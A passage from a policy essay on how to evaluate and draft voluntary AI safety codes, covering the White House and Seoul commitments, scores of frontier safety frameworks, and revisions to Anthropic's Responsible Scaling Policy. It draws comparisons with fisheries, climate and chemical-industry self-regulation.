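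Even for acid rain and the ozone layer, the effect of setting a goal was probably small. Most countries that cut the pollution behind acid rain had decided to do so for their own reasons. The possible exception was the United Kingdom, where Margaret Thatcher's government changed its position after 1986. But German and Scandinavian pressure, a growing Green vote and the arrival of North Sea gas also encouraged that change. On the ozone layer, campaigners and sympathetic governments may have used the goal of eliminating ozone-depleting chemicals to press for earlier deadlines. In both cases, a large coalition already wanted action. Benveniste and colleagues found no sign that a goal by itself had persuaded reluctant governments.

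This is discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI declaration will inspire its signatories, but the study has limits. The goals appear inside binding treaties, so it did not test free-standing codes. They also describe distant ends, whereas a code of conduct sets out what signatories should do now. Some are vaguer than the study's definition suggests. For example, the goal in the acid rain convention was for governments to reduce pollution gradually and "as far as possible". A goal might also have stopped a policy, such as one on fishing, from getting even worse, which would not show up as a costly change.

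### Comparing signatories with outsiders

Most codes lack thirty years of data on 133 countries, but an assessor can still use a simple comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside experts tested 40 per cent of signatories' new AI models in the year before a code and 70 per cent in the year after. The code's sponsors would be tempted to claim a rise of 30 points. But over the same period the figure for non-signatories rose from 30 to 50 per cent. They had signed nothing, so cheaper tests, worried customers or something else must have produced their 20 points. The estimate subtracts that from the signatories' rise:

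(70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 30 − 20 = 10

The gap between the two groups was 10 points before anyone signed and 20 points at the end, so the estimated effect of the code is the 10-point increase. Comparing the groups only at the end would double that estimate.

The estimate is correct only if the signatories would also have risen by 20 points without the code. They might have risen by more, because companies already expanding their safety work are more likely to sign. In that case, the true effect is below 10 points. Other errors make the code look less effective than it is. Signatories may improve in the months before signing, which raises their starting figure. Outsiders may copy the code without joining, a possibility Simmons raises about treaties, and this raises the comparison group's final figure.

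Adjusting for more differences can hide a code's effect if the code caused some of those differences. Simmons describes a study of 148 international conflicts in which Benjamin Valentino and colleagues found that the killing of civilians depended on military strategy and not on whether a state had ratified the laws of war. She notes that the treaties might have influenced the choice of strategy, in which case the analysis would hide their effect. Similarly, if a code led signatories to hire larger safety teams, an assessor who compared them only with outsiders that had equally large teams would miss that effect.

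There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so a single company can change the result. Suppose six developers sign and each ends at 70 per cent. If one of them had ended at 10 per cent, the group's average would be 60 and the estimated effect would be zero. If eleven of twelve developers sign, the comparison group is one company, which has a one in twelve chance of improving least even if the code does nothing.

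The outsiders may also be poor comparisons, because they are smaller, work under another government or sell a different product. Many developers have signed several codes within a few years, so a change after one signature may be a delayed response to an earlier one. The EU's AI Act makes the comparison harder still because it binds both signatories and outsiders. An assessor facing these problems should report a range instead of a single number.

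### The 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed attempt to score AI companies against such promises concerns the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. These were national commitments, but many of the same companies later signed international codes. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

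- to have people probe their models for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- to encourage outsiders to report flaws
- to mark or label audio and images made by AI
- to report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail
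- to prioritise research on risks to society
- to build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and disease

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or none. For example, one indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments were vague.

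The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. In the later conference version, Wang and colleagues revised some scores and put the average at 53 or 54 per cent. The table uses the earlier figures.

| Group | Companies | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0 |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 42.5 |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3 |
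| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 6 | 74.4 |
| Other companies | 10 | 39.0 |

Scores also varied widely between commitments. The average was 17 per cent for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, and 34 per cent for encouraging outside reports. The average for labelling AI-made content was 92 per cent, but many companies received full marks because they did not make audio or image models. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

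These figures measure disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, so a company could fulfil the other seven privately and still score badly. This is especially likely for the protection of model weights, where publishing details could help a thief. A company could also earn a point for one action while another of its actions worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

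The study also has no baseline, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before they signed or score any company that never signed. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could pick up actions taken months before the first signatures. The average score of 52 per cent is therefore consistent with the code having changed a great deal or nothing at all.

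Comparing the groups doesn't solve this. The July signatories had slightly more time than the September ones, but both had at least fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July companies' existing business practices were closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly did not develop models.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* is an earlier check that looked more closely at how well companies had met their commitments. Published a year after the first signatures, it quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI, for example, paid outsiders to find flaws but excluded problems with its models, which complied on a generous reading but left out the flaws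 that mattered most for AI safety.

### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor can avoid most of these problems only by starting before companies sign. The baseline should cover each company's last few major releases and reach back to before negotiations began. Companies may improve to qualify, as IMF members perhaps did. For each release, the assessor should record which tests the company ran, who ran them, how long they took and whether the results changed anything. Much of this information is private, so the sponsors of a code should ask for it while companies still want to join.

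The assessor should then name a comparison group before seeing any results. Non-signatories are the obvious choice. If there are too few, the assessor can also use companies that join later, up to the date they join. When a code covers only some of a company's models, the assessor can compare those with the rest. For example, the first version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so an assessor could have compared how a company treated those with how it treated its weaker ones. This comparison would understate the code's effect if the company used the new procedures for all its models.

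The assessor should look at decisions that put the signatory at a disadvantage, such as delaying or withholding a finished model while a rival sells a similar one. Spending on safety is another useful measure, preferably as a share of staff and computing power, since the total will rise anyway in a growing company. All of these measures can mislead. For example, companies also delay products because of ordinary faults, and a company that has withheld nothing may not have built anything dangerous. The assessor should therefore count how often tests revealed a serious problem and record what the company did each time. It also helps to ask the people involved whether anyone mentioned the code when they made the decision, and to check the written record.

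Finally, the assessor should decide in advance when to measure and what result would count as no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment. Six months is long enough to see whether documents have appeared, but a company may not release a major model in that time, so the assessor should wait to measure conduct until each signatory has released one. A second measurement a year or two later would show whether any effect had faded, as von Stein believed it did for Article VIII.

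## Writing commitments that can be checked

An assessor can compare a company's conduct with a code only if the code clearly describes what it requires. Vague wording often caused disagreement when Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 White House commitments. Drafters can prevent much of this disagreement by specifying who must act, what they must do and by when, what threshold triggers the duty, who decides whether a model has reached it, and who may change the text. The table gives invented wordings for a code on AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

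| Choice | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The industry should test its models | The company that trained the model must test it |
| What act | Take appropriate steps to assess the risk | Run the attached test and publish the result |
| By when | In a timely manner | At least 30 days before release |
| Which threshold | If the risk is severe | If novices using the model complete the test task at least twice as often as novices using only a search engine |
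| Who decides | If the company judges that the model has reached the threshold | If either the company or a named outside laboratory finds that it has |
| Who may change the text | The company may update this policy | The board may weaken a duty only after 90 days' public notice, with reasons, and not for a model already in training |

A strong wording is easier to check, but it may be a bad rule. Suppose novices using a search engine succeed at a task 1 per cent of the time. A model that raises this to 2 per cent reaches the threshold in the table. A model that raises success on another task from 40 to 75 per cent does not, although it is probably more worrying.

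Deadlines are the simplest commitments to get right. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. If the policy had only required "regular" tests, a delay of three months might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic responded by loosening the requirement to every six months, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

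Thresholds are much harder to check, even when they contain numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set one in February at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Readers noticed that the wording could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified the first meaning in April, but there is still no settled way to measure that pace.

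When the measurement is uncertain, the result may depend on who makes the judgement. Earlier that February, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet an older threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that must pay for extra safeguards once its model reaches a threshold has a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it.

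### Scoring the fisheries code

The Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries is one of the few voluntary codes that outsiders have scored country by country. Members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted it in 1995. Under its article on fisheries management, states should set limits for each fish stock and decide in advance what they will do if fishing exceeds them. Frontier AI frameworks have much the same structure. But the article also uses phrases such as "appropriate measures", which give each government wide discretion.

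In *Not Honouring the Code*, Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues (2009) assessed 53 countries that together landed 96 per cent of the world's marine catch. They turned the article into 44 questions and scored each country from 0 to 10 on every one. No country reached 70 per cent overall. Only six (Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia) could plausibly have scored 60 per cent or more, given the uncertainty in the scoring. Twenty-eight countries, which landed about 40 per cent of the catch, scored below 40 per cent. The researchers suggested that a binding agreement might now be necessary.

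Vague wording may have contributed to these results, but the study can't show this because it did not compare precise clauses with vague ones. A low score also doesn't prove that the code had no effect. The study does show that somebody has to turn general clauses into questions before anyone can score them. If outsiders write the questions fourteen years later, a government can reply that it never agreed to them. The states could have negotiated the questions along with the code.

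*Sustainability Implications of Honouring the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (Coll et al., 2013) later compared the compliance scores with ecological indicators and found that fishing had become more sustainable in countries that complied better. This suggests that the practices in the code are useful. It is weaker evidence that the code caused the improvement, because a government that manages its fisheries well would score highly on both measures with or without the code.

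### Precision in the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but its drafters faced the same choices. Each country must submit a new climate target every five years, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to reach it. Hours before governments adopted the agreement, American negotiators found "shall" where they had expected "should" in a clause on emission cuts by rich countries. The conference changed the word to "should". A binding duty to cut emissions might have required the consent of the US Senate, which President Obama was unlikely to get.

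*The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) argues that a commitment's effectiveness depends on its precision and on ways of holding states to account, as well as on its legal force. A more binding text may also lead states to stay out or promise less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 partly supports this point. It gave industrial countries exact, binding targets, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target.

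Loose wording makes promises hard to compare. Some countries promised cuts from a past year's emissions, while others promised cuts from their own forecasts. Suppose a country emits 100 units today, forecasts 150 for 2030 and promises to emit 20 per cent less than the forecast. It can keep that promise while emitting 120, a fifth more than it does now. In 2018, governments agreed on rules requiring countries to explain the baselines and assumptions behind later targets. It probably helped that they attracted nearly every country with a loose text before tightening part of it, though the rules still let each country choose an easy target.

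### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments use a similar division between procedure and substance. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one.

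In the most demanding sentence, companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if these measures cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. According to the text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Outsiders can easily check the promise to publish because it names the companies, the document and the summit by which the document is due. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check because the company sets the threshold, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the eight numbered paragraphs. A company could therefore keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it.

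Sixteen companies signed at first. The UK government added more on 7 February 2025, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, puts the number of later signatories at four in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table shows the position in December 2025, based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list of the documents companies have published. An asterisk marks the companies that joined later.

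| What the company has published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia*, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

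At the February 2025 deadline, six of the original sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, takes these figures from a tracker run by The Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Midas Project (2025) gave no company more than a B- and named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among those that had failed to meet some part of the commitments. It found vague thresholds even at companies that had published on time.

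Ten of the original sixteen companies now have a framework, the same number that had fully or partly complied at the deadline. The total number of companies with a framework was still twelve in March 2026. Companies seem to have either published around the deadline or not published at all, and the Seoul text includes no consequence for missing the deadline.

Some of the published frameworks would have existed anyway. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and in an update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to one it had published in December 2023. The deadline probably influenced Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because all three published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. These companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, so the Seoul commitments may have mainly affected the timing.

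### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The paper also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice in any framework on each criterion.

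| Part of the framework | Median score (%) | Score from copying the best practices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 | 47 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 | 39 |
| Reducing risks | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | 18 | 54 |

The gap between the columns suggests that companies could write much better frameworks without inventing anything. The gap is largest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so scientific uncertainty about AI is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

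Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. On costly decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", and it was unclear who had the final say. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

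These scores measure documents, so a careful company with a short framework could do badly. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry. Neither objection affects Stelling and colleagues' narrower point that outsiders often can't use the frameworks to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. This matters more now that some laws require companies to publish a framework.

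### Has a framework ever held back a model?

Anthropic's framework is the clearest case of one changing a release, though the evidence comes from the company itself. Its original policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that, to meet the ASL-3 set, it developed classifiers, programs that detect and block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It activated the safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. The framework therefore seems to have affected how Anthropic released a model, which is more than symbolic adoption.

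The same month also shows why an assessor should read the revisions. On 14 May, Anthropic changed the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against several kinds of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the standard took effect.

Anthropic announced longer delays in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough yet. Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of another model during further testing.

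An assessor should look for decisions like these, which set a developer back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But he attributed the training delay to a wish for "a higher standard of safety", not to any specific incident. News reports do not connect any of the delays to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. The delays also followed growing criticism of the company from AI safety researchers, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They show that a developer can hold back a model voluntarily, but they are weak evidence that a written framework made it do so.

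By then, the policy no longer required Anthropic to pause.

### Who may change the text

A code for a fast-moving technology needs a way to change. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies publish the changes and their reasons. This is better than silent revision, but companies can weaken their rules as freely as they strengthen them. The Paris Agreement's clause is more careful. It lets a country adjust its target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Lawyers disagree about whether this forbids a weaker target, but a government that wants one at least has to explain itself.

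Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. Anthropic's version history lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions added checks, such as the one in April 2026, which gave the Trust power to approve the outside experts who review the company's risk reports. The procedure makes changes visible, but it doesn't give critics any time to object before the changes take effect.

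### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The most consequential revision of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the earlier version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. The new version separates measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

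Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because rivals might skip their own tests. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused loses influence over safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

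Anthropic also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. One company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone, and government action had been slower than Anthropic had hoped.

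Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise of a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October. The goal had an owner, a date and a test, but Anthropic wrote it and judged the result itself. The company also describes such goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments".

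Many people had understood the earlier policy as a promise. One critic of the change, writing on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. The critic argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter thought Anthropic had broken a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

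Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, disagreed. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the original idea was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, which required only that falling short would be embarrassing. He also told critics that he had always expected a policy this new to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. His account fairly reflects his own published views, which had discussed escape clauses, but it is a weaker answer to people who heard something firmer from his colleagues.

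In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own frameworks without adding new reports. They also thought that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

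### Clauses that depend on rivals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy already let the company loosen its restrictions. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the 2024 version was much broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025, but promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

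Such clauses address a real problem, since a company might reasonably refuse to promise safeguards unconditionally while its rivals do without them. But if every company measures its own risk against the others', each can cite the others to justify lowering its standards. Stelling and colleagues found such comparisons in several frameworks and warned that they could weaken standards across the industry.

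Anthropic's 2026 policy reverses the condition, so that the company starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match them, delaying its own models if necessary. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay its models.

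A condition that involves every competitor is difficult to meet. Suppose there are five rivals and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Anthropic would also have to know about those safeguards, and it admits that it will often lack the information. A stronger clause would name the competitors that count and let an outside body decide whether they meet the standard.

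These clauses are also in some tension with Amodei's account of how companies influence each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that rivals often copy a responsible practice after a few recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. If this effect is as strong as he believes, going first puts a company at less of a disadvantage than the collective-action argument implies. The effect is probably stronger for practices that require little sacrifice than for long pauses.

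### When loose wording is better

Precise rules have disadvantages. Tests go out of date quickly, so a code that names a specific test may soon require companies to run a useless one. Companies can also follow a precise rule's wording but not its purpose, as some banks did under the Basel accord. Severe consequences can discourage honesty. Williams and Freund explain that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if it would then have to pause or buy very expensive safeguards.

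The last problem is a good reason to have an outside evaluator decide, since it would not have the same incentive, but a much weaker reason to remove the consequence. Scientific uncertainty also affects only some of the choices in a code. Nobody yet knows the right threshold for biological risk, but a company can still say who will make the decision, when it will publish the results and how much notice it will give before weakening a rule. Codes can leave the tests open to revision and be strict about everything else.

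### The New Delhi commitments

Between the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the New Delhi summit in February 2026, attention moved from severe risks, including existential ones, to AI's practical impact (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages that developers have tended to neglect. The signatories included Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen as well as global companies.

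Neither promise requires a company to hold back a product. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of how people used their models in 2025, so the first promise required little of them. Better performance in more languages can also bring in customers. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies keep flexibility in choosing tools and evaluation methods. High compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the commitments had changed anything.

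Their defenders have other aims. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, India's technology ministry wants evidence on jobs, skills and productivity that governments can use to make policy. Partnership on AI, in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, similarly welcomes data that would let researchers and communities check the effects of AI for themselves. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, describe the language commitment as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy.

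Multilingual testing also has a safety purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry paper on weapons and hacking risks, notes that some dangerous knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English. A company that tests only in English may therefore underestimate what its model can do. If each company chooses its own method, one can translate a few questions, another can hire native speakers to attack its safeguards, and both can report that they have complied. A shared minimum test for each language would let outsiders tell the two companies apart, and it would cost far less than delaying a model.

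## Deciding who may join and what membership is worth

The New Delhi commitments may have attracted so many kinds of company partly because they required little. Every sponsor of a voluntary code has to decide how much to require, since companies won't sign if the burdens outweigh the benefits.

Economists analyse this choice with the theory of clubs. A golf club charges its members for something many of them can enjoy at once and the club can keep from outsiders. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. The main burden of membership in such a programme is following its rules, for example by polluting less than the law allows. Everyone benefits from the cleaner air, but only members can use the programme's name to show customers, investors and regulators that they do more than the law requires.

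A programme's name is valuable to its members because outsiders can't easily see how a company behaves. For the same reason, a company can join, use the name and skip the work, which Potoski and Prakash call shirking. A programme can discourage shirking with outside audits, published results and penalties. If it doesn't, and outsiders notice the shirking, the name loses its value for honest members too.

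Outsiders may also fail to reward good conduct. Consumers often tell pollsters they would pay more for a cleaner product, but then leave others to pay. Investors may punish a company for staying out of a programme its rivals have joined, but never reward it for joining.

### How demanding to make the rules

Stricter rules change companies' conduct more and make membership better evidence of good conduct, but they also drive some companies away. A large membership helps make the club's name better known, but once every company has joined, membership can't help anyone identify the leaders.

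Suppose that twelve developers might join a code and that each safety test it requires drives one of them away. Suppose also that members run every required test and would have run none of them otherwise. If the code requires *s* tests, 12 − *s* developers join, and the total number of extra tests is

*s*(12 − *s*)

A code that asks each member to run two extra tests attracts ten developers, for a total of 20 extra tests. Asking for ten tests attracts only two developers, and the total is again 20. The total is highest, at 36, when the code asks for six tests and six developers join. Asking for a seventh would add five tests, one from each remaining member, but one developer would leave and the six tests it had been running would be lost.

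A more valuable membership makes this trade-off easier. If some benefit persuaded developers to accept two more tests before leaving, the best choice would be seven tests for each of seven members, or 49 in all. But this calculation gives every developer equal weight. If the developer with the most dangerous model would leave if a fifth test were required, a code with four tests might do more good than one with six.

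A code can keep both kinds of company as members by having tiers. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, has four levels from Certified to Platinum. A frontier AI code could require every member to publish a safety framework and reserve its top level for those that let outsiders test their models before release.

Companies also need some assurance that a code's rules won't change unfairly after they join, and the public needs to know that the sponsor won't quietly weaken the rules. ISO, the international standards body, changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members agree.

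A programme that offers larger rewards doesn't always attract more members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) balanced recruitment against standards in its voluntary programmes. They found that government programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and they link this to the programmes' design. An agency that relaxes the law for a company probably has to demand a lot from it first.

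### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

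King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the programme using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, an example of what economists call adverse selection, where a club attracts the members it least wants.

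Members also improved no faster than non-members. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies. This adjustment relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it can't rule out a modest effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. But toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half, so the association could have pointed to large reductions by its members even if the programme had achieved nothing.

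The industry may have gained a better reputation anyway. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A polluting member could benefit from this without changing its conduct.

Expelling members that break the rules may help a programme avoid attracting the worst performers. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes and more than 4,000 American companies. At least one programme attracted the more polluting companies, and another attracted the cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting the more polluting companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Because the study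 covered only four programmes, some other difference between them could explain the result.

Andrew King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. From 2005, members had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. An early draft of one study found that members then began to pollute less than non-members, and *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) cited it as evidence for outside monitoring. But the published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*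 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

The content of the codes may explain these results. If a code requires a procedure for reducing waste but sets no level of reduction, a company can pass the audit and pollute as much as before. Similarly, AI developers could pass a safety audit without becoming any safer if they were checked against thresholds they had set too high to matter.

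The evidence on accidents in the years before certification is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

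Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not emissions because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies therefore had their own reasons to use what they learned about preventing accidents. AI developers likewise have a strong interest in stopping thieves from copying their models and a weaker one in preventing misuse that harms strangers. A code that works mainly by spreading good practice is therefore more likely to help prevent theft than misuse.

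### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins by sending a letter of commitment from its chief executive and must then publish a yearly progress report, which the Compact doesn't verify. The Compact deliberately made joining easy so that companies with serious problems could learn from others. Georg Kell, then its executive director, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments".

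Berliner and Prakash tested whether learning and shared norms were enough to improve the conduct of companies that joined the UN Global Compact. They followed nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and used several methods, including difference-in-differences and matching, to separate the effect of joining from earlier differences between companies. Members did worse than non-members on fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, where change was costly, and improved only on more superficial ones. Critics call this bluewashing, after the colour of the UN flag.

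The study covers only American companies, which already face fairly strict laws on many of these subjects, so members elsewhere might have more to learn. But the United States was a reasonable place to look for an effect because it had an active local network of members, which supporters of the Compact consider important for learning.

The Compact has removed thousands of companies from its list for failing to report. At first, a company lost its place after four years without a report, and from 2009 after two. A company that reported on time could stay even if its conduct got worse. The Compact had a procedure for complaints about serious abuses, but its website did not show the complaints or their results. Its many expulsions are therefore weak evidence of how members behaved, though they show that a club can strictly enforce reporting without policing conduct.

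### ISO 14001 and its outside audits

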